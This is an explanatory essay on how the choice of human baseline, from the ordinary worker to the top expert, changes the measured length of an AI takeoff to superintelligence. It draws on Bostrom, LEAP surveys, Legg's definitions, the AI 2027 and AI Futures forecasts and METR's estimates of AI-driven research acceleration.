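# Which human baseline starts the clock on AI takeoff

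## What has to be fixed before a takeoff can be timed

An AI takeoff is the passage from AI about as capable as people to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task, from proving theorems to running a company. The takeoff interval is the calendar time this takes. Its length matters mostly because it affects how people could respond. Over decades, governments could pass a law, find that it works badly and pass another, but if the takeoff took only weeks, everyone would have to rely on whatever they had prepared beforehand.

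The main difficulty is deciding when the interval starts, because "about as capable as people" does not specify a date. Todd (2026) points out in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that by September 2026 AI had reached 94% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems with known answers, while large effects on employment and economic output had yet to appear. Starting the clock at the mathematics result would therefore give a very different interval from starting it when large effects on employment appear.

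Some definitions of takeoff don't need a human baseline. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a survey of about a dozen rival meanings, includes one from the AI researcher Paul Christiano that refers only to economic growth. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Another definition, from Tobias Baumann, tracks the share of economic activity that autonomous AI carries out. Baumann argues that AI will probably pass people in some domains well before others and so never cross a single "human level". This objection is fair, and anyone who defines takeoff as a move from one level of ability to another has to answer it.

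### Bostrom's curve

The best-known definition of that kind comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom plotted the capability of the most advanced machine against time, with horizontal lines marking levels of capability. The lowest line is the human baseline, which stands for a representative adult with "the information sources and technological aids currently available in developed countries". Takeoff begins when the machine reaches this line. The civilisation baseline is higher, at the point where a single system matches the combined intellectual capability of all humanity. Takeoff is complete when the machine reaches the top line, strong superintelligence, which is "a level of intelligence vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal".

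Bostrom also marked a point on the curve called the crossover. After it, the machine gets better "mainly" through what it does itself, and outside developers contribute less. In the text, he says only that a system may pass this point sometime during the takeoff. In the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6*, Katja Grace describes the drawing as placing it after the human baseline and before the civilisation baseline. She takes the shape of the curve as an example and probably not a prediction.

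A human baseline needs a fixed year, and Bostrom fixed both baselines at 2014. A person with a 2026 chatbot is a much stronger competitor than the same person with a 2014 search engine. If the baseline included whatever tools people currently have, it would rise as AI improved, and AI might take far longer to cross it, or never clearly do so.

Bostrom's endpoint is also further off than ASI as defined above. An AI could beat the best human at virtually every task and still fall well short of outthinking eight billion people put together. He called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days. Those labels apply to the interval up to his endpoint. The interval from the same start to ASI is shorter, so the labels may not fit it.

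The graph also has a single vertical axis, which works if machine ability is one quantity that goes up. It works less well for a system that does research mathematics but botches something a competent office manager would get right, because that system is above the human line at some tasks and below it at others. The graph leaves out cost too, so a machine that matches an adult for a million dollars an hour sits at the same height as one that does it for ten dollars an hour.

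### Whose performance, how many tasks, at what cost

To turn Bostrom's line into an event with a date, one has to make three choices. The first is whether the AI must match an ordinary worker, a top specialist, or perhaps a whole research organisation. The second is coverage, the share of tasks on which the AI must match that baseline. The third is a cost condition, which can range from no limit to cost parity, where the AI does the work for no more than a human would be paid.

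The Forecasting Research Institute made all three choices explicit for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing survey of AI experts, of "superforecasters" with strong records in forecasting contests, and of the public. LEAP's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as follows:

| Choice | LEAP's setting |
|---|---|
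| Whose performance | The 90th-percentile professional, at the standard of 2025 |
| Share of tasks | At least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation |
| Cost | Running costs no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labour |

The 90% requirement applies within *every* occupation, so the last occupation to reach it sets the date. If AI could do nearly all the work of programmers, accountants and translators but only 80% of the work of family therapists, the clock would not start. The cost condition refers to what the system costs to run, which may differ from the price a customer pays. The system must also be commercially available, so a stronger model that a company keeps private does not count.

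LEAP put the question to its panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI in this sense would exist before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047. A forecaster with exactly the median expert's numbers thinks there is a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%) and does not reach even odds until some time between 2050 and 2065, so "experts expect AGI in 2050" is not quite the right summary. The forecasts were also for when most of the panel would *agree* that AGI exists, which could be years after it first does.

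In a footnote to the same post, LEAP says its AGI question is about the first commercial system to exceed "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Compared with the post's other baseline, this one uses a different person, a vaguer share of tasks and no cost condition. If a careful survey team can switch baselines within one post, casual users of "human-level AI" presumably do it often.

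The 2050 figure probably deserves little weight. The same wave of the survey asked how long a software task, measured in human working time, AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours. Before the survey had even closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd, who sits on the panel, found that experts had also underestimated progress on other questions over the previous 18 months, and that superforecasters had underestimated it by more.

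*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI Futures Project in November, puts the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028 at 35% to 65%, depending on the forecaster. To count as TED-AI, a system must match or beat the best human specialists in almost every kind of cognitive work. This is a harder standard than LEAP's, both in the humans it compares AI with and in the share of tasks it covers, yet the forecast is some two decades earlier. Although definitions explain some disagreements about AI timing, this one exists because the two groups expect different things to happen.

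### What moving the start does

If *S* is the date of the starting point and *E* is the date superintelligence arrives, the takeoff interval is *E* − *S*. Choosing a starting point that is one year later shortens the interval by one year but doesn't change when superintelligence arrives.

Suppose AI matches an ordinary office worker in January 2028, matches the top expert in January 2038, and reaches superintelligence in January 2040. A writer who starts the clock at the office worker reports a takeoff of twelve years, while one who starts it at the top expert reports two. If the first calls this takeoff slow and the second calls it fast, they still agree about every event and differ only in their choice of baseline.

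The same shift also matters proportionally more when the interval is shorter. A one-year shift is a twelfth of the first writer's takeoff and half of the second's.

There are two ways to misuse the subtraction. The first is to apply it when the same starting event comes late, because it only describes what happens when someone picks a different event to start from. If a shortage of chips delayed expert-level AI by a year, it would very likely delay superintelligence too, and the interval might not shrink at all. The second is to take the two dates from different forecasters, because both have to come from the same picture of the future. With the LEAP panel's median as the start and the AI Futures Project's dates as a later milestone, AI would seem to overtake the world's top experts about twenty years before it matches a good professional.

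The interval can therefore also be zero or negative. A strict enough starting point, such as matching humans on literally every task at a human's wage, might come after an AI that is superhuman at *virtually* everything.

### Why the curve might steepen

To measure how fast AI moves from one baseline to the next, forecasters need a scale. Many use effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. A method that gets the same result with a tenth of the computing power counts the same as ten times as many chips. Because these quantities grow so quickly, people count them in orders of magnitude (OOMs). Each OOM is a factor of ten, so a thousandfold increase is three OOMs.

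A milestone can then have a position on the scale as well as a date. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated the effective compute required for the Automated Coder, an AI for which a leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Their model gives the date when AI reaches that level.

The pace along the scale can change, because AI can do AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces better AI. Better AI finds better algorithms sooner, and those algorithms produce still better AI. Bostrom defined the rate of improvement as the skilled effort going into a system ("optimization power") divided by the system's resistance to improvement ("recalcitrance"). He expected the effort to surge once AI supplied much of it.

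Grace's guide breaks that argument into ten steps, though Grace did not find it convincing. One of the guide's examples shows how weak such a feedback loop can be. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, Google saves 0.05% of its working time, and its next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. A tool has to help with nearly all of the work before the loop has much effect.

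METR, an independent evaluation group, spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace by autumn 2026, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimate of a doubling is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the assessment on trust.

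If the doubling is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If extra computing power adds *c* OOMs a year and better algorithms add *m*, effective compute grows by *c* + *m* OOMs a year. To double that growth while computing power grows as before, algorithms have to add *c* + 2*m*, which is 2 + *c*/*m* times their old rate. That is three times the old rate if the two sources used to contribute equally, or two and a half times if computing power contributed half as much as algorithms.

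Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which the two count about equally, so the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of their product. If computing power for experiments stays on trend, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts the multiple at four to nine. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so after some months at the faster pace the multiple might be nearer ten. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about twelvefold.

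Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts both the poll and the assumption about experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as the explanation, but not in computing power for experiments, and a company whose researchers had just become more productive would have strong reason to give them more of it. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the latest models instead of an older one, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its headcount. Tadepalli estimates that this implies researchers work about 1.3 times as fast, which would raise the overall pace by only 10% to 12%, but expects the true effect to be somewhat larger. The objection about experiments seems right, so Cotra's tenfold figure is better read as what would be needed if computing power for experiments had stayed on trend.

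Taken at face value, METR's central numbers suggest that Anthropic has not reached Bostrom's crossover, which requires progress to come "mainly" from AI. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI accounts for 0.8 out of 2, or 40% of current progress. This calculation is shaky, because humans and AIs multiply each other's work. Anthropic would lose 40% of its progress without the AIs, but it might lose nearly all of it without the humans. One way to compare the two properly is Cotra's milestone of research parity, the point at which losing the AIs would slow a field more than losing the humans.

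Each order of magnitude of effective compute makes AI a better researcher but also leaves harder problems for the next one. If the gain in research ability outweighs the added difficulty, the loop keeps accelerating by itself; otherwise, progress settles back towards the pace at which companies can buy chips and hire people. Tadepalli adds that even a strong loop inside AI research might stall on the way to superintelligence, since other fields need data that AI research does not produce, and METR's findings have no bearing on that.

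The loop also affects how much the choice of starting point matters. If the top expert is two OOMs above the ordinary worker, superintelligence is two OOMs above the expert, and AI advances at a steady OOM a year, the interval is four years from the worker and two from the expert. If the pace instead doubles once AI reaches the expert's level, the intervals are three years and one. Both are a year shorter, but the interval from the worker is now three times as long as the interval from the expert, rather than twice as long.

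## Starting at the ordinary worker

Starting the clock at an ordinary worker gives a long takeoff interval, because AI usually matches average performers before it matches the best. The simplest argument for starting there is that "human level" plainly means the level of an ordinary adult. A standard that only a few specialists could meet would put most humans below human level. The usage dates back to at least the early 1970s, when the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists on when computers would show intelligence "at adult human level" (Müller and Bostrom, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016).

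An ordinary baseline also marks roughly when AI can compete for most people's jobs. If AI matches the median accountant, it is at least as good as half of all accountants. If it matches the median worker in occupations that employ 60% of the workforce, it is at least as good as 30% of all workers at their own jobs. A clock that starts at the 90th percentile, like LEAP's, starts only when AI is as good as nine accountants in ten, and by then many of them may have lost their jobs.

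Because this clock starts early, it also gives the most warning. A government that begins to prepare when AI reaches the median worker may waste some effort if progress then stalls, but one that waits for AI to match the top expert may have no time left to pass a law.

### Legg's scale

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind who helped popularise the term AGI, defends an ordinary baseline in *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (2025), an episode of the company's podcast. He defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. He sets the bar there because an AI that met a lower one would still fail at things we expect of people, and many people would fail to meet a much higher one. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including the abilities of the rare people who invent new theories in physics or write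 great symphonies. ASI lies somewhere beyond that, though Legg says every definition of it he has tried has had significant problems.

Legg would check for minimal AGI in two stages. Testers would first give the AI a large collection of tasks on which they know how people typically perform, and a single failure would rule it out. If it passed them all, a team with permission to look inside the system would spend a few months looking for any cognitive task that people can typically do and the AI can't. If they found none, Legg would accept it as minimal AGI for most practical purposes.

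So the human baseline is low, but an AI has to meet it across a very wide range of tasks, and one stubborn weakness could delay the start for years. In December 2025, Legg's examples were learning a new job over time and reasoning about what is in a picture. Models have improved a lot since then. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) looks at OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an AI has to work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally agreed, but neither gave a definition or a test. A result like Astra's can't establish that AGI has arrived under Legg's test, because an AI fails the test if it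 can't do even one ordinary task.

Legg puts the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50%, a forecast he has held since 2009. He expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, so if minimal AGI arrives in 2028, full AGI follows between 2031 and 2034. On his view, starting the clock when AI matches the most extraordinary people (close to the AI Futures Project's TED-AI) rather than typical people shortens the interval by three to six years. The gap is a quick estimate from a conversation, so it deserves little weight by itself.

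### What experts said in 2012 and 2013

Müller and Bostrom used the ordinary worker as the baseline in a survey of AI experts, and asked directly about the takeoff interval. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as AI able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such AI existing. Müller and Bostrom then asked them to assume that it would exist at some point, and to estimate how likely it was that, within two years and within thirty years of that point, there would be machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions".

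The invitations went to four groups. These are the median answers:

| Group | Replies | Year with a 50% chance of the start | Chance of superintelligence within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 5% | 55% |
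| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 10% | 75% |

Someone who held exactly the overall median views would give a 65% chance to a takeoff of between two and thirty years, and a 25% chance to a longer one or none at all. But the 75% in the last row is high largely because of the people from the AGI conferences, who supplied 42% of the replies and belonged to a small movement committed to building general AI. The other groups' medians were between 50% and 60%. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, a 2017 survey that reused the definition, points out that only the 29 most-cited authors were leading experts in AI.

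The survey at least asked each respondent for both ends of the interval. Its endpoint is easier to reach than ASI because it covers only "most professions", but its starting point is harder to reach in one respect, because many professions are physical. The answers also predate modern language models. Müller and Bostrom wanted to gauge opinion and didn't treat the results as well-founded predictions.

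They also cite an earlier poll of 21 participants at a 2009 conference on AGI. The participants gave AI a 50% chance of passing a school exam for nine-year-olds by 2030 and of doing Nobel-level research by 2045, so the choice of baseline could move the start of the clock by fifteen years.

Not all later surveys kept the ordinary-worker baseline. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) made Müller and Bostrom's definition more demanding by requiring machines to be better than humans at all tasks and also more cost-effective. Differences between the two surveys' forecasts could therefore come from the new wording as well as from changes in opinion.

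### Three different medians

One of the experts wrote back to Müller and Bostrom that they couldn't say what a "typical human" is. This was a reasonable complaint. For almost any skill, the median performer could be:

- the median adult, counting everyone who never learned the skill;
- the median member of the profession that uses it;
- the median person if everyone had had that profession's training.

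In an invented example, all 1,000 adults in a town, ten of them mathematicians, take a test that asks them to prove 100 theorems. The 990 others prove none, so the median adult scores zero. The median mathematician scores 60. If all 1,000 had studied mathematics for as long as the mathematicians did, the median adult might score only 25, because people who choose mathematics are probably better at it than most people would be with the same training.

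Suppose an AI proves its first theorem in early 2030, improves by ten theorems a year, and is part of a superintelligence by January 2040. It beats the median adult, who proves no theorems, at once, the median trained person in mid-2032, and the median mathematician in early 2036. The takeoff therefore lasts ten years, seven and a half, or four, depending on the baseline, and a writer could describe each as the time from "median human" to superintelligence. If the AI only has to match the median adult, even a machine that can't prove any theorems qualifies.

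In real mathematics, AI has already passed all three medians. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists several results that would be far beyond a typical mathematician, including a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers. But the medians are far apart for any skill that few people have learned. They almost coincide for reading a bus timetable or writing a letter, which nearly everyone in a rich country has been trained to do. AI research is much more like theorem proving than like writing a letter, so the baseline is very ambiguous for the skill that matters most to takeoff.

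*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades AI by the percentile of human performance it reaches: the 50th is Competent, the 90th Expert and the 99th Exceptional, while Superhuman AI outperforms everyone. It counts only adults who have the relevant skill, so it would compare an AI's written English only with that of literate, fluent speakers. A general system earns a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks. Emerging AI, the level below Competent, equals or somewhat exceeds an unskilled human. The median adult would be at about that level in mathematics.

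This rule removes the 990 townspeople from the comparison, but someone still has to decide who counts as having the skill. The median person who has finished a programming course, for example, is presumably much less skilled than the median professional programmer.

Legg co-wrote the paper, which classes his definition of AGI as Competent, but the two definitions match poorly on specialist work. Most people can't prove theorems, so testers using the podcast version of his definition would leave theorem proving out. Testers for Competent AGI would include it, and the AI would have to match the median person who can do it. Competent AGI could therefore come years after minimal AGI. It could also come first, because it requires success at only most tasks, while Legg's test allows no failures.

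Genewein and colleagues, again including Legg, start from Competent AGI and describe it as roughly as intelligent as a single human. But no single human can match the median lawyer, the median programmer and the median translator at all three jobs. They also set an unusually distant endpoint, a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. A takeoff from Competent AGI to that endpoint would be longer than one from Competent AGI to ASI as defined here.

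For employment, the right comparison is the median member of the profession, because a firm that needs its accounts done would otherwise hire an accountant, not a random adult. But Morris and colleagues associate job displacement with Expert AI rather than Competent AI, and expect Expert AI to be less likely to do tasks incorrectly. If they are right, the ordinary-worker clock starts some time before most of the job losses, so it gives better warning of them but is a less accurate guide to when they happen.

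### Whether this clock starts too early

Ordinary workers don't do AI R&D. Legg accepts that minimal AGI need not revolutionise the world, since the typical person won't find the successor to quantum theory. AI might therefore match ordinary workers for years before it speeds up its own improvement much. Suppose it matches them in 2027, takes over AI research in 2033 and reaches superintelligence in 2034. This seven-year takeoff would seem gradual, even though most of the acceleration would come in the last year. A government that expected equal change each year would see little in the first six and wrongly conclude that it had little to worry about.

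Cotra makes a related point in the Planned Obsolescence blog post *Not all short timelines are created equal*. People who expect AGI within a year or two are disproportionately likely to mean a mild version of it, which makes them seem to expect a longer takeoff than they do. But part of the disagreement over AI risk is real. Cotra suspects that many people who are relaxed about the risk think AI will change the physical world only slowly even after it automates scientific research, and redefining AGI would not change their minds.

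If the ordinary-worker baseline is read loosely enough, the clock has already started. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* gives OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5, both from 2024, as examples of AI at the average human level. It adds that such systems have fitted in fairly smoothly and that most users find them similar to a smart but limited temp. On this reading, takeoff began about two years ago, and its start gave people very little guidance about what to do next.

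A defender of the ordinary baseline can answer that AI's abilities are uneven, so by the time its weakest abilities reach the ordinary level, its strongest will be well beyond it. Genewein and colleagues accordingly expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start. AI also doesn't need to be an AGI to help with research. The AI assistance that METR tentatively credited with most of Anthropic's speed-up came from systems that may well still fail Legg's test. So there may be no quiet years between AI reaching ordinary ability and progress speeding up. I think this answers the objection well, but it undermines the claim about early warning, because a clock that starts only when AI's weakest abilities reach the ordinary level could start after progress has sped up.

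Companies can also copy AI. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that sustaining Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years, but a company with an artificial researcher could probably run twenty times as many copies within hours by moving computers from other work. In Cotra's square-root model, twenty times the research labour would make discovery about 4.5 times as fast, if the copies left enough computing power for experiments.

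But the copying argument only works if the copied system can do research. Twenty copies of a median AI researcher might speed up research a good deal, while a million copies of an adult who has never studied mathematics would prove no more of the town's theorems than one would. The argument therefore supports starting the clock at the median member of the profession, with AI research among the professions covered, but gives little support for starting it at the median adult. Even with good researchers to copy, the gain is uncertain. Human teams benefit from members who know different things, and Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how far a group of near-identical models can do the same.

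## Starting at the top expert

A company with thousands of copies of a median AI researcher would still need its best people to decide what the copies should work on. Once AI can do the best researchers' work too, the company no longer needs people for research. The main reason to start the clock at the top expert is that people no longer slow progress after that point, so the takeoff interval measures little besides how fast AI improves itself. This choice rests on the expectation, stated by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*, that whoever has AI that can take over AI research will use it to build better AI and will quickly end up with superintelligence.

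In the earlier example, where AI takes over AI research in 2033 and reaches superintelligence in 2034, this clock shows a takeoff of one year instead of seven. A government would get a much better idea of how fast AI is advancing, but only a year before superintelligence.

### The best in one field or in every field

"Top expert" can mean the best person in one field or the best people in all of them. The argument from self-improvement depends only on skill at AI research, so it naturally starts with the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which matches the best human AI researchers and can fully automate AI R&D. The Automated Coder (AC) is narrower, because people still have to choose the experiments. TED-AI is far broader, because it must also match the best lawyers, economists and chemists at the cognitive parts of their jobs.

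People who expect a fast takeoff tend to treat TED-AI as one more thing for automated researchers to build. People with long timelines usually dispute this step because data from other fields may be scarce. Tadepalli finds this objection plausible but hasn't studied it closely. The longer the step takes, the more the length of the takeoff depends on the baseline. If SAR arrives in 2027, TED-AI in 2034 and superintelligence in 2035, the takeoff lasts eight years measured from the top AI researcher baseline and one year measured from the baseline of top experts in general.

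The word "superintelligence" is confusing here too. Mowshowitz uses it for both SAR and TED-AI, and Tadepalli treats a forecast of TED-AI in 2027 as a forecast of superintelligence in 2027. If TED-AI already counts as superintelligence, a takeoff that starts there has no length. ASI as defined here comes later, because an AI that only matches the best experts is not yet much better than they are.

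### The AI 2027 forecast

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, told a detailed story in which AI goes from coding assistant to superintelligence by the end of 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. The calculation behind the story's final year comes from Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*. They assumed that a superhuman coder would arrive in March 2027 and that computing power for training would stop growing, then estimated how long the rest would take:

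| Milestone | What the AI can do | Human-only time to the next milestone | Speed-up multiplier | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding in AI research, as well as the company's best coder | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no time at all | 5 | March 2027 |
| SAR | All the work of the best AI researcher | 19 years | 25 | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, with a lead over the company's best researcher twice as large as the best researcher's lead over the median one | 95 years | 250 | November 2027 |
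| ASI | Every cognitive task, with a lead over the best professional twice as large as the best professional's lead over the median one | – | 2,000 | April 2028 |

The first three also have to work 30 times as fast as people and be 30 times as numerous, while using a small share of the company's computers.

The human-only time is how long the company's researchers would need to reach the next milestone with the same computers and no help from AI. The multiplier is the factor by which AI speeds up algorithmic progress. At a multiplier of 5, one week with AI brings as much progress as five weeks without it. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times as fast, but the overall multiplier is only 5 because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run, interpret the results and decide what to try next.

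Between SAR and the superintelligent AI researcher there are 19 years of human work. At 25 times human speed this would take nine months, and at 250 times it would take four weeks. The multiplier climbs from one figure to the other along the way. If it rises by the same percentage with each human-year of work completed, a stage takes

*H* × (1/*a* − 1/*b*) ÷ ln(*b*/*a*)

calendar years, where *H* is the human-only time and *a* and *b* are the multipliers at the start and the end. For this stage the answer is 0.30 years, a little under four months, which matches the median from Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation. For the last stage it is 0.16 years, again the same as theirs. So the 95 years of human work in the last stage take about two months.

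The takeoff lasts about 13 months if counted from the superhuman coder to April 2028, the median date for ASI. It lasts nine months from SAR and five from the superintelligent AI researcher. These figures are differences between median dates, which can differ from the median length of the interval. The simulation's median for the stage that starts with the superintelligent AI researcher, for example, is two months rather than five. A stage can overrun by far more than it can finish early, so the median date for ASI, which comes after three stages, is later than the stages' typical lengths would suggest. The 13-month figure does match the median length, because the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 in every run.

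The uncertainty is much larger than any of these differences. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range for ASI runs from June 2027 to after 2100, so the takeoff from the superhuman coder could last anywhere from three months to more than seventy years.

They were also unsure how far apart the early starting points are. The 15% in the table is the chance that the first superhuman coder is already a SAR, in which case the two clocks start together. They gave 55% to the possibility that the coder lacks some skills because nobody has trained it on the right tasks. The remaining 30% went to a deeper scientific obstacle, such as needing far more data than a person to learn the same thing. They thought human researchers would need roughly two to fifteen years to overcome it.

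### What the AI Futures Model changed

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced this forecast with a single simulation of when the milestones arrive and how long takeoff lasts. The new model starts takeoff at AC, which is easier to reach than the superhuman coder. SAR is also easier to reach than before, because it now only has to match the productivity of a company's best researchers and no longer has to be 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous. Since the name stayed the same, a reader comparing "SAR to ASI" in the two forecasts could easily miss that the later one starts from a lower standard.

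The model also added TED-AI. To meet its test, an AI must be able to fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. The simulation first calculates skill at AI research, then converts it into general skill. The AI Futures Project calls this conversion very rough, and Tadepalli doubts the same step.

The biggest change was the role of research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Once AI does all the coding, a company's progress depends mostly on how many experiments its chips can run, so faster coding adds little. Better taste still helps a great deal because the company learns more from each experiment.

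Taste alone can keep progress accelerating only if it improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. The AI Futures Project summarises the outcome as a ratio, *b*, which is the time AI takes to double the pace of research divided by the time the previous doubling took. If *b* stays below 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

In the AI 2027 forecast, *b* was about 0.7, while in the new model's median case it is 1.2 when only taste improves. If the first doubling takes four months, ten doublings (a thousandfold speed-up) take 13 months with *b* at 0.7 and almost nine years with *b* at 1.2. Takeoffs in the new model are usually faster than the nine-year figure suggests, because computing power and coding also improve, but the example shows why the new model gave a longer takeoff.

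The doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they sped up at least as sharply as in AI 2027. But AI 2027 assumed a superhuman coder in 2027, and among the simulations that also reach one that year, the 17% share rises to 35%. In the model, AI's taste is more likely to improve quickly when its coding does. The two forecasts are therefore closer for a takeoff that starts in 2027 than for takeoffs in general.

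With Lifland's parameters, the model gave a 26% chance of going from AC to ASI within one year and a 43% chance within three. Lifland's own estimates were higher, at 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and producing chips and its automation of the wider economy. The model's median takeoff was therefore longer than three years, while Lifland's was shorter.

With the clock started at the superhuman coder, the model gave a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as AI 2027's median of about a year. Most of the rise from 26% presumably comes from starting the clock at a harder milestone.

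Kokotajlo used the same model with different parameters and got about one year from AC to ASI. In a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland attributed most of their disagreement about takeoff to how quickly AI's research taste improves. Kokotajlo set this parameter to 3.0 and Lifland set it to 2.1. Changing only that number in Kokotajlo's version lengthens the takeoff from 1 year to 1.75 years, so disagreeing about one parameter can matter as much as choosing between two starting points.

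### How the forecasts moved during 2026

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario. If that pace continued, the scenario's year-long takeoff would start later and take half as long again, running from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July they thought the pace was nearer 75%.

In the spring, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave earlier dates. Coding agents had improved faster than expected, so Kokotajlo moved his median for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier. The clock would start sooner, but the gap between the AC and TED-AI medians hardly changed.

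In August, Lifland and colleagues added a way of estimating when AC will arrive, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median guesses were that AI had already doubled programmers' speed, that the gain beyond normal speed would double every five months, and that AC would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so this simple version puts AC in spring 2028.

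The same update made very fast takeoffs less likely. In the earlier simulation, a company benefited from a better algorithm immediately, but in the updated one it first had to train a new model, as real companies do. Evidence about research taste supported faster takeoffs. After seeing results from a forthcoming test by P-Zero Research, Lifland raised the estimate of how quickly taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3, while Kokotajlo stayed at 3. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

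According to the AI Futures Project, Brendan Halstead, a co-author publishing a forecast of this kind for the first time, directly adjusted the interval from AC to TED-AI. Halstead gave each simulated takeoff a maximum length of two years, five years, ten years or no limit, each option equally likely, to allow for AI that speeds up the production of computing hardware. Halstead also gave a quarter of them a minimum length of six months, in case real research contains delays that the model leaves out. Both adjustments are sensible, but their numbers are plainly Halstead's guesses.

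The November update changed the forecasts much more. Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's findings at Anthropic imply that AI is speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model. Kokotajlo had also put the chance of SAR arriving before 2029 at only 50%. Now every forecaster on the team expected SAR in 2027.

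They used several methods to date it:

- keeping only the simulations that show a 1.7-fold speed-up in November gives a median of February 2027;
- extending the recent trend in research taste gives July or September 2027;
- extending the speed-up that staff report gives mid-2028.

The first date moves later if the simulations must also match the much smaller speed-up, about 1.2-fold, that the team estimated for May.

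The team gives TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, which suggests they think AI could well go from the best AI researcher to the best expert in everything within months. Mowshowitz is a little more cautious and puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

If the 1.7 is right, self-improvement is well under way before AI can do the best researchers' work, which weakens the case for starting the clock at SAR. SAR marks the point at which people stop holding research back, but much of the acceleration comes earlier. In the AI 2027 forecast, research is already running at five times its human pace when the superhuman coder arrives. An interval that starts at AC would include this earlier acceleration, though even that start now looks rather late.

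### How much of this is guesswork

In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that their takeoff forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement, because there wasn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

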